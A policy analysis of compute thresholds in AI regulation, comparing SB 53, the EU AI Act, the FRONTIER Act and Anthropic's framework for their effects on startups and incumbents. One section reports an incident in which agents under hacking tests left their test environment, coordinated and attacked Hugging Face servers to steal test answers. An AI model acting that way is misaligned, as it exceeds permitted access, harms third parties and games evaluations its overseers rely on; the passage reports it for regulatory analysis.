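It is harder to say what a 1.5% rise in reducible loss would mean to customers. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, with no matching acceleration in an index of its models' capabilities. A small difference also matters more when two laboratories are competing for first place. But the developer may not be behind for long. If training efficiency improves about sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*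 (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates, the developer can make up for a 10% cut in compute in about three weeks, but needs more than seven months to make up for a threefold cut.

### Other reasons for a smaller training run

Developers also use less compute for reasons unrelated to the law. A more efficient training algorithm lets a developer build the same model for less money. Distillation produces a smaller model that keeps most of the larger one's ability and is cheaper to run, which matters to a company that answers millions of questions a day.

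Reinforcement learning has changed how much capability a developer gets from a given base model. In the figures below, from 凤凰网, a lower loss is better. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
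| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in pre-training loss. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that this acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

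The state laws count reinforcement learning toward a model's total compute, so shifting compute to it from pre-training doesn't by itself reduce the total. The shift helps only if an operation of reinforcement learning improves the model more than an operation of pre-training. The scores suggest this was true for some time, which gave developers a commercial reason to start from a smaller base model.

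Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each question. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the cap on an AI agent's computing changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. This extra computing doesn't count as training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that reasoning models could therefore leave the EU's threshold measuring something other than the real source of capability.

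All these changes would shift models downward across the whole range, without leaving a gap just above a legal threshold. They should also appear at developers that the law doesn't cover or that have little to fear from it.

### The evidence around 10^25

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a strong model trained with unexpectedly little compute. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters on each token. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

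DeepSeek's training compute was about a third of the 10^25 threshold, which is much too low to suggest avoidance. A developer that wanted the strongest possible model without European systemic-risk duties would have used just under 10^25 operations. By the Chinchilla law, stopping at a third of that raises the reducible loss by about 19% and avoids no further duties. DeepSeek also had a better reason to use less compute. Caputo describes how the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, so Chinese laboratories had to get more out of fewer or weaker chips.

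Many other developers went past the EU threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25, most of them released after EU negotiators had agreed on that figure in December 2023. But this is weak evidence about the effect of the duties themselves, which started to apply only in August 2025, and a few smaller firms may have held back.

If a forecast makes no allowance for avoidance, a count far below it could suggest that developers are keeping models under the threshold. A smaller shortfall would be hard to interpret because the forecasts are so uncertain. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. If the true count were 130, we couldn't tell whether developers had kept 35 models below the threshold or the median forecast was too high.

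The records are also thinnest where bunching would appear. Epoch AI notes that as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, models near it are less likely to meet Epoch's criteria for notable models, and their developers are less likely to document them publicly. A startup's model at 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore never enter the data. A lack of visible bunching below the EU threshold could mean that no firms are avoiding it, or that the firms avoiding it are too obscure to track.

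### Anthropic's disclosure about 10^26

The most important evidence about the American threshold comes from Anthropic, which disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that many had taken considerably less. McCandlish clarified on social media that the totals included reinforcement learning and other later training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

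The details suggest that a company in this position was not staying below the threshold on purpose, though an outsider might suspect it. It would gain nothing by keeping a model well below 10^26 rather than just below it, because a model at 4 × 10^25 could use more than twice as much compute without creating any new duty in California.

Anthropic also had little to gain by staying below the threshold, since it already publishes a compliance framework under SB 53. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of large models, pointed out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. If either did, Anthropic owed the company-wide duties anyway, and keeping its other models below the threshold would have let it avoid only some reports on individual models.

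Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He expects that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. The loss figures that Anthropic released with the article fit this account. 凤凰网 reports that the loss stayed at 0.279 across three Claude models between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and to 0.237 with Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released.

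McCandlish says the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic proposes would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. If so, Anthropic is unlikely to be proposing it to keep its own models out of the law.

The disclosure still doesn't rule out a Claude model trained to just below the threshold, because "under 10^26" covers 9.9 × 10^25 as well as 2 × 10^25. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the total training compute for each model, but no American law requires it to.

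A small training run doesn't mean a small company could have produced the model, either. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories also need it for experiments and for generating training data. At 2024 prices, a challenger could rent the computing for a run of 8 × 10^25 operations for $56 million. But to get the same model, it would also need the methods Anthropic found through those experiments.

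### How far off outside estimates can be

Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov, for example, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, the output of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the disclosure, he lowered his estimate to the output of about 25,000 chips and guessed that Anthropic had used a more precise number format, which halves the number of operations each chip does per second.

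Half the chips at half the speed give a quarter of the original figure, or about 7.5 × 10^25. The first estimate was three times the American threshold and the second is below it, though both come from someone who studies these models closely. If $5 million is at stake, avoidance would leave a gap from 10^26 to about 1.4 × 10^26, which is too narrow to find with estimates that can be wrong by a factor of four. Such estimates can still show that a model is far from a threshold, as with DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published the numbers needed for the calculation.

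Developers have little reason to publish more. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure had competitive disadvantages. Anthropic gave only an upper limit for most of its models.

SB 53 won't fill the gap, because its basic transparency report doesn't have to include training compute. The state's public summaries of safety incidents must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The EU will produce slightly more information, because the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. The list won't show how close other models came to qualifying.

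### What a model below the threshold escapes

SB 53's safety frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly risk summaries cover only a company's frontier models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes the clause on those summaries, which covers risks from the developer's internal use of "its frontier models".

A Claude model could lead the capability rankings and still be exempt from all these duties because Anthropic trained it efficiently. If Anthropic stopped publishing system cards for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would not break SB 53's reporting rules.

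This affects challengers as well as safety. If an established laboratory builds a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a less experienced rival needs 1.2 × 10^26 to match it, only the rival owes transparency and incident reports for its model. These duties cost little, so the harm to the rival is small, but in this case the law favours the incumbent even though no one has tried to avoid it.

### Whether the threshold left the Hugging Face incident uncovered

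IT之家 reports that McCandlish said relying only on the 10^26 compute threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face outside regulation. His original post credits this point to a review by California, but the news report omits the attribution. He was probably referring to the state report announced on 18 November 2026 in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

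The incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models were told to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Agents running on the models reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face's servers to steal the test answers. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

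OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. The incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law has thresholds for harm as well as the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the official may not have been referring to compute.

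SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. The law defines a frontier model by its training, not its release, so what OpenAI called a "prerelease model", as quoted by Common Dreams, could still count. But if every model involved was trained with less than 10^26 operations, OpenAI had nothing to report, whatever the agents had done. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train them, so McCandlish's explanation could be right.

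Another explanation, which doesn't depend on compute, is how the statute defines a critical safety incident. It lists four kinds. Two require death or bodily injury, one after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other after a developer loses control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. LawAI, a legal research group, concludes that none of these three fits the Hugging Face breach.

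It is less clear whether the breach fits the fourth kind. That kind covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not escape, which favours including the breach. But someone would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the breach revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the breach may meet one or more of these conditions but doubts that it meets them all.

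*Would OpenAI have had to report the incident?*

| Training compute of the models | Under SB 53's list of incidents | Under a list that included any escape from testing |
|---|---|---|
| All below 10^26 | No | No |
| At least one of those responsible above 10^26 | Only if the fourth kind applies | Yes |

A lower compute threshold alone would therefore not have been enough. If the models took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train, a threshold of 10^25 would have made them frontier models, but OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it was of the fourth kind. The governor's announcement recommends expanding incident reporting, which would address the narrow list of reportable incidents.

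Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the original, SB 1047. That bill had a broader list of reportable incidents, including some in which a model acted without a user's request. But it also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, plus a cost condition. If OpenAI's models were below 10^26, SB 1047 probably would not have covered them either.

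## Check whether the line still marks the frontier

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* recounts that no model on the market had used 10^26 operations when the Biden administration put that threshold into its 2023 executive order. xAI's Grok 3 became the first known model above it in February 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since written the same number into law. But bigger budgets now push more developers over a fixed threshold, and better training methods let developers build strong models without reaching it. Changing the number to correct one of these problems tends to make the other worse.

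### Growing budgets push more developers over the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A model counts as notable if it set a record, cost a great deal, attracted many users or citations, or matters historically.

Epoch first estimated the compute used in the largest training run of each future year, based on how much developers would invest in chips, how much computing each dollar would buy and how long the run would last. On past trends, that compute grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Epoch then measured how far other models from 2010 to 2024 fell below the largest run at the time, and assumed that future models would be spread similarly, with slightly more near the top. It assumed the yearly number of notable models would grow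 by 18%, drew simulated models from the resulting distribution, and counted those above each threshold.

*Epoch AI's projected notable models above 10^26 operations*

| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Trends continue | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

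These figures count models, so they don't show how many companies would have duties. Thirty models could come from six developers with five each. Epoch also counts a base model and its later refinements as one model, and leaves out unannounced models. The near-term figures may be too high. Epoch's data rely partly on outside estimates of compute, and IT之家 reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

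The direction is easier to predict than the number. If computing prices keep halving every 2.1 years, the $70 million run of 2024 will cost about $18 million by late 2028, which a startup with good investors could afford. If the largest run keeps growing 4.6 times a year, it will be almost a hundred times larger in three years, and a threshold set at a tenth of today's largest run would be about a thousandth of the largest run then. Most developers crossing the threshold for the first time would be far behind the leaders.

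Incumbents were already covered, so nothing changes for them, but a follower takes on new duties for a model that the leaders overtook years earlier. This process is further along in the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows roughly two new models a month above 10^25 during 2024.

### Better methods let strong models stay under it

Better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute. In the legal article *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text. Ho and colleagues estimate that, overall, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

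*Compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today, if efficiency improves sixfold a year*

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost at 2024 prices | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 0 | Just over 10^26 | $70 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $12 million | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million | No | No |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 | No | No |

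The sixfold rate is an average, and newcomers benefit from it only if they learn the methods. The rate could also be too low. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models, those models were more efficient than they looked.

A follower can gain from this trend because it can reproduce last year's best model with much less compute and stay exempt. But leading laboratories usually have new methods first, since they employ the researchers who invent them. A newcomer with plenty of chips but less efficient methods may then owe duties that a more capable incumbent doesn't. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object that a compute threshold also steers research toward designs that use less compute. They think lawmakers should make that choice openly, if at all.

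If every developer eventually fell below the threshold, the law would burden nobody, so it would neither protect incumbents nor improve safety.

Growing budgets and better methods can make the law cover the wrong companies, even if the number of covered developers stays the same. A follower with a weak but expensive model can cross the threshold in the same month that a leader releases a stronger one below it.

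### What a revenue test can repair

Adding a revenue condition to a compute threshold can only remove developers from coverage, not add them. This helps as training budgets grow and more developers cross the threshold. A startup that trains a model with 10^26 operations for $18 million in 2028 would have only SB 53's light duties, no matter how many other startups had done the same.

A revenue condition doesn't make the law cover an established laboratory whose models all take 8 × 10^25 operations. The laboratory has far more revenue than the law requires, but it never meets the compute condition. Changing the $500 million figure wouldn't affect that.

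Lawmakers could cover the laboratory by lowering the compute threshold, and the revenue test would make this much less burdensome for small firms. If a law has one tier of duties and applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, lowering its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds no duties for a company with $20 million in sales. Under SB 53, however, the lighter duties depend on compute alone, so lowering the threshold would require that company to write transparency and incident reports, though not a safety framework.

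A lower threshold wouldn't stay effective for long either. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold ten times lower would cover a model of a given capability for only about 15 months longer.

### Who can change the number

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold by a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the original law gave it. This is much quicker than passing a new law. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the AI Act lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to change the threshold. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, which lets it regulate one very efficient model without covering every startup of similar size.

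A threshold that can change creates uncertainty, because a startup planning next year's training run has to guess where the threshold will be when the run finishes. The Commission has not yet changed the number, even though models above it have been common since 2024. A single number also can't correct both problems, since raising it to 10^26 would exempt Europe's smaller developers but also some of the best models in the world.

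In California, only the legislature can act on the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. Startups can see a change coming and argue against it in public, and no official can suddenly bring them under the law. But large companies can argue against it too, and lawmakers are slow. Suppose the department recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027, the legislature passes it that September, and it takes effect in January 2028. By then, on Ho and colleagues' estimate, developers would need only a sixth of the compute to reach the same performance as when the department chose the number.

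### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Lawmakers could instead set the threshold as a share of the largest training run, such as a tenth. If the largest run today takes 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. At Epoch's growth rate it would rise to 4.6 × 10^26 in a year and 2.1 × 10^27 in two, without anyone passing a new rule.

A relative threshold would benefit followers most, because a challenger would have no duties until its training runs came close to the leaders' in size. If trends continue, Epoch's model projects that 11 notable models in 2030 will have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with 235 models above 10^26. The first figure is yearly and the second is a running total, but the difference is still large. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of that year will take a thousand times the compute of 2025's largest, so a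 fixed threshold would then cover runs that are very small by comparison.

A relative threshold would require regulators to make developers report their compute, which they keep secret. A company also couldn't be sure of its status in advance, because that would depend on what its rivals trained. A single very large run could exempt every other developer. If one developer used 10^28 operations, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise to 10^27, and a laboratory at 9 × 10^26 would lose its duties even though its models were as dangerous as before. A relative threshold also makes the efficiency problem worse, because it rises while the best laboratories need less compute to reach a given capability.

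### Testing what the model can do

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A capability test would cover a strong model whether its developer trained it with 10^27 operations or distilled it cheaply from another model, and it would exempt a large but harmless model.

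Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. A small developer might have to pay for an evaluation just to learn that it was exempt, and it would find out only after training the model.

A fixed capability threshold would also cover more small firms every year. If the sixfold trend continues, a capability that costs $70 million in computing today will cost about $320,000 in three years, at the same computing prices. Even a tiny startup could then meet the definition. Covering that startup might be right for safety, since a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous whoever made it, but it would be harsh on competition. Officials could instead raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but they would then have to explain why a capability they once treated as dangerous no longer needs the same safeguards.

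### Testing the company by its research spending

A laboratory that learns to train with less compute usually keeps spending on research. The spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose in a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) would therefore still cover it.

This approach misses a small, efficient company with a dangerous model, the problem that DeepSeek illustrated. It also depends on what counts as research. Obligations would still begin abruptly at a spending threshold, so a company near it might cut research to stay below. But a laboratory can't cut much research and still catch up, so few serious challengers would do this for long.

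Two federal proposals of 2026 include spending tests, and they use them very differently.

### The scope of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the states' compute threshold and adds tests that apply to the company. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It also defines two higher tiers based on the company's totals, including affiliates, for the preceding 36 months.

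| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

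An earlier discussion draft, released in June, used a revenue threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, explained the switch to a spending threshold as a way to focus on a "handful of companies" and leave out startups.

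The numbers only partly support Franklin. The most demanding duty applies only to the largest developers, which helps challengers. But the federal bill's sales threshold of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of SB 53's $500 million. A company like Reflection, with $7.3 billion in computing deals, could easily spend $1 billion in 36 months. If it also trained a model above 10^26 operations and sold slightly more than $50 million of services, the federal bill would require a safety framework and yearly audits, while California would require only basic reports.

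The change would also take effect quickly. Developers would check the totals on the first day of each month, and a newly large developer would have 90 days to publish its framework, or until a year after the law passed, whichever was later. According to Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model over an imminent catastrophic risk, including models from the smallest developers. A 45-day suspension might put a startup with a single model out of business, while a company with ten products might survive it.

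The spending definition includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a company that hires more safety testers moves closer to the next tier. It also counts a cost whether accountants treat it as an expense or an investment, so a company can't stay under the threshold simply by reclassifying costs.

The FRONTIER Act's company tests don't solve the efficiency problem, because the spending test applies only to developers that have already passed 10^26 operations. A laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on AI but keeps every training run at 8 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier developer under the Act.

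Officials couldn't fix this later, either. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and would require a review at least every two years. It gives no power to lower the thresholds even though it tells the Under Secretary to consider algorithmic efficiency, which is mainly a reason for a lower compute threshold. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind, so California couldn't fill the gap with its own threshold. Startups and efficient incumbents would both gain a more dependable exemption than they would have under the EU's rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

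### The scope of Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, a month before the FRONTIER Act. It proposes duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train.

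Counting only revenue from AI leaves out the supermarket chains and banks that Chilson worries about. A company such as Google could argue that little of its revenue comes from AI, but it would still meet the spending condition. A laboratory with investors and no sales would also meet it if it spent enough.

The four invented developers from the earlier comparison show how the rules differ. Suppose the new laboratory and the mid-sized firm each spend $400 million a year on AI, the retailer spends $150 million, and the established laboratory spends $10 billion. Suppose also that their spending and revenue have been steady for three years, and that the retailer earns almost nothing from AI.

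| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | 10^25 with no company test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory: no revenue, 2 × 10^26 | Light duties | Lowest tier | Exempt | Full duties |
| Mid-sized firm: $300 million, 3 × 10^25 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Full duties |
| Retailer: $50 billion, 1.5 × 10^26 | Full duties | Lowest tier | Exempt | Full duties |
| Established laboratory: $20 billion, 8 × 10^25 | Exempt | Exempt | Full duties | Full duties |

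Anthropic's framework is the only one of these rules that covers the incumbent and exempts everyone else. That result depends on the invented spending figures. If the new laboratory spent $1.1 billion a year, it would have to meet every requirement in Anthropic's framework before it had any customers. The FRONTIER Act would leave it in the lowest tier until its sales passed $50 million.

Anthropic's proposal also adds more obligations at its threshold than SB 53 does. A developer that meets the criteria would have to write a safety framework, publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator, run a security programme and test its own defences against intruders. There is no tier of lighter requirements below the threshold to help it prepare. If these duties cost $50 million a year instead of $5 million, a company just over the revenue threshold would spend 10% of its AI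 revenue on compliance.

Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED responded that a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars, so a handful of promising startups could arguably meet the threshold. WIRED's point is good because those startups are the most likely to challenge the leaders.

### The dispute over 10^25

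David Sacks argues that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is no longer near the frontier. EconoTimes reports that the leading models take about 10^27 operations, roughly 100 times as many. Sacks therefore expects the threshold to burden smaller developers.

McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers. According to IT之家, he reasons that Anthropic can't see its rivals' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models probably fall between the two thresholds.

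Sacks may well be right about the largest training runs, but the largest run doesn't always produce the most capable model. The Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations used less than ten times the threshold he criticises, and may not have exceeded it. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a developer could match today's 10^27-operation model with only 10^25 operations in about two and a half years.

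American law already uses the lower figure in another field. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Treasury rule, in effect since January 2025, that bans some American investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations.

McCandlish's argument doesn't make 10^25 alone a good marker of the frontier. Developers were passing it twice a month in 2024, and many of those models are now obsolete. A law that used only that threshold would do much of what Sacks fears. If the law also included Anthropic's revenue and spending tests, a startup could train a model far above 10^25 and stay exempt.

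Sacks's objection depends on whether the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October kept those tests. The evidence that it did is indirect but fairly good. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the June framework. The company's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* had limited its proposed rules in the same way, to companies above 10^25 that also met the revenue or spending figure. In December, McCandlish still described the lower threshold as one for large developers.

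News coverage of the draft mostly concerned other clauses. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised the draft's treatment of evaluators, state laws and the government's power to block a model. Anthropic then promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese news analysis, named five companies that would meet both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. But it took those conditions from the June framework, so the list doesn't establish what the draft contained. Sacks criticised the bill "as written" in the post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, and the wording of the coverage clause would decide the matter.

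If the bill includes the company tests, Sacks's claim that it would sweep in "most of Silicon Valley" is wrong about the near future. But he said "eventually", and his argument is stronger over the longer term. A training run of 10^25 operations gets cheaper every year, so almost any company that trains its own general-purpose models will soon pass that threshold. Coverage would then depend only on the company tests. The $500 million threshold would rise with inflation but not with the growth of the AI industry, and a successful coding or legal-software company that trained its own models could reach it. 陈 makes a related complaint that established companies can adapt at the lowest cost, while latecomers must pay a great deal to enter.

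Both arguments are about companies that have grown large. A startup with $20 million in revenue and $50 million in research spending would remain exempt under the revenue and spending tests however cheap computing became. Sacks could address his concern by asking for higher revenue and spending figures, or for a tier of lighter rules just above them, while leaving the compute threshold at 10^25. Raising it back to 10^26 would help only companies that were already large and still trained their models below that level, which quite likely include some leading laboratories.

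### How long the exemption may last

The case for exempting small firms rests partly on the belief that they can't build dangerous models. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it approved of exempting startups because they were "less likely to develop powerful models". Better training methods weaken that reason every year. Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones or more so.

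California's lawmakers treated the exemption as provisional from the start. They found that more legislation may be needed for models from smaller companies and for models "behind the frontier". A startup could therefore lose its exemption without growing, if the legislature decided that the models it could build with a few million dollars had become dangerous enough to regulate.

A founder who raises money because of the exemption should plan on it lasting a few years. In California, the founder would at least have warning, because a change would come through a bill. In Europe, the Commission could act faster. The FRONTIER Act would give small developers the most secure exemption, since officials could only raise its thresholds, but Congress could still change the law after a serious incident involving a small company's model.

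## Weigh what companies' support and opposition show

People often judge a law's effect on competition by who supports it. They expect incumbents to back a law that protects them from new entrants, and newcomers to oppose it. If a law burdens only incumbents, they expect incumbents to oppose it and exempt newcomers to welcome it, or at least not lobby against it. This reasoning assumes that companies lobby mainly to gain an advantage over their competitors, so it helps to know when a costly rule would give them one.

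### When a costly rule pays

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave economists the standard explanation of why a large firm might raise its competitors' costs rather than undercut their prices. The firm can drive out competitors by selling below cost, but it loses money while it does so. If it raises their costs instead, they sell less straight away, and it can charge more or take their customers even if none of them goes out of business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

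For a large firm to gain from a rule it backs, the rule has to cost its rivals more than it costs the firm, often much more. Suppose the rule adds $3 to the cost of each unit that the smaller firms sell. They produce less, which pushes up the market price, but customers also buy less, so the price rises by only $1.50. The large firm gains if the rule adds less than $1.50 to its own average cost. If the rule adds $2, the large firm loses, even though its rivals' costs rise more.

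Unlike the costs in this example, most AI compliance costs are fixed, so they give a rival no reason to sell less while it stays in business. But Hviid and Olczak (2015) show in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that raising fixed costs can still be profitable if it pushes a rival out or stops one from entering. A company that backs a costly rule can then profit even if its own costs rise by as much as its rival's, or more.

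Suppose two firms share a market, and each earns $160 million a year before fixed costs of $100 million. If only one firm served the market, it would earn $360 million a year before fixed costs.

*Invented example: a new rule costs both firms the same*

| Added yearly cost for each firm | What the rival does | Backer's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays | $60 million |
| $5 million | Stays | $55 million |
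| $70 million | Leaves | $190 million |

In the last row, both firms would lose $10 million if they stayed. Hviid and Olczak argue that the rival would be the one to leave, because no firm would pay to raise its industry's costs and then leave the industry.

A company that wanted this kind of moat would therefore ask for very expensive duties that also applied to its rivals. The published estimates for frontier laws are closer to the middle row, where the backer only loses money. An exemption makes the strategy worse still, because the backer pays for duties that its small rivals avoid.

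### Who took which side on SB 1047

SB 1047 had a single tier of duties and a threshold that only very expensive models would meet, so it should have been an easy test of whether companies' support and opposition show whom a threshold protects.

| Who | Expected to be covered? | Position | What the position suggests if taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed | A burden on incumbents |
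| Google | Yes | Opposed unless amended | A burden on incumbents |
| Meta | Yes | Critical | A burden on incumbents |
| Anthropic | Yes | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Unclear |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Yes | Supported | A moat |
| Y Combinator, a startup investor | Very few of its startups | Opposed | A moat |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A few of its companies | Opposed | A moat |

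The investors made the moat argument openly. But Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill. All the major AI companies were either lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were, although a member doesn't always agree with its trade group.

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it shared his aim of safe frontier models but wanted the federal government to write the rules. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since Kwon did object to making state agencies responsible for biological and nuclear risks. But Kwon wrote nothing about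 the threshold or the cost of complying, so OpenAI's opposition is weak evidence about either.

Google complained that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Meta said the bill would discourage an important way for startups to compete, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, and Wiener answered that the bill didn't cover startups. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models at the time, so rules on open models threatened its own strategy as well as the startups that used them.

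Musk said the bill was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it because of AI's risk to the public (Fortune, 2024). The bill would have applied to xAI, according to *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024). xAI was a challenger, only a year old and trying to catch up with OpenAI, but it was also rich enough to be covered. Musk's support could therefore count as evidence for or against the claim that the bill protected incumbents.

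### What Anthropic asked for in 2024

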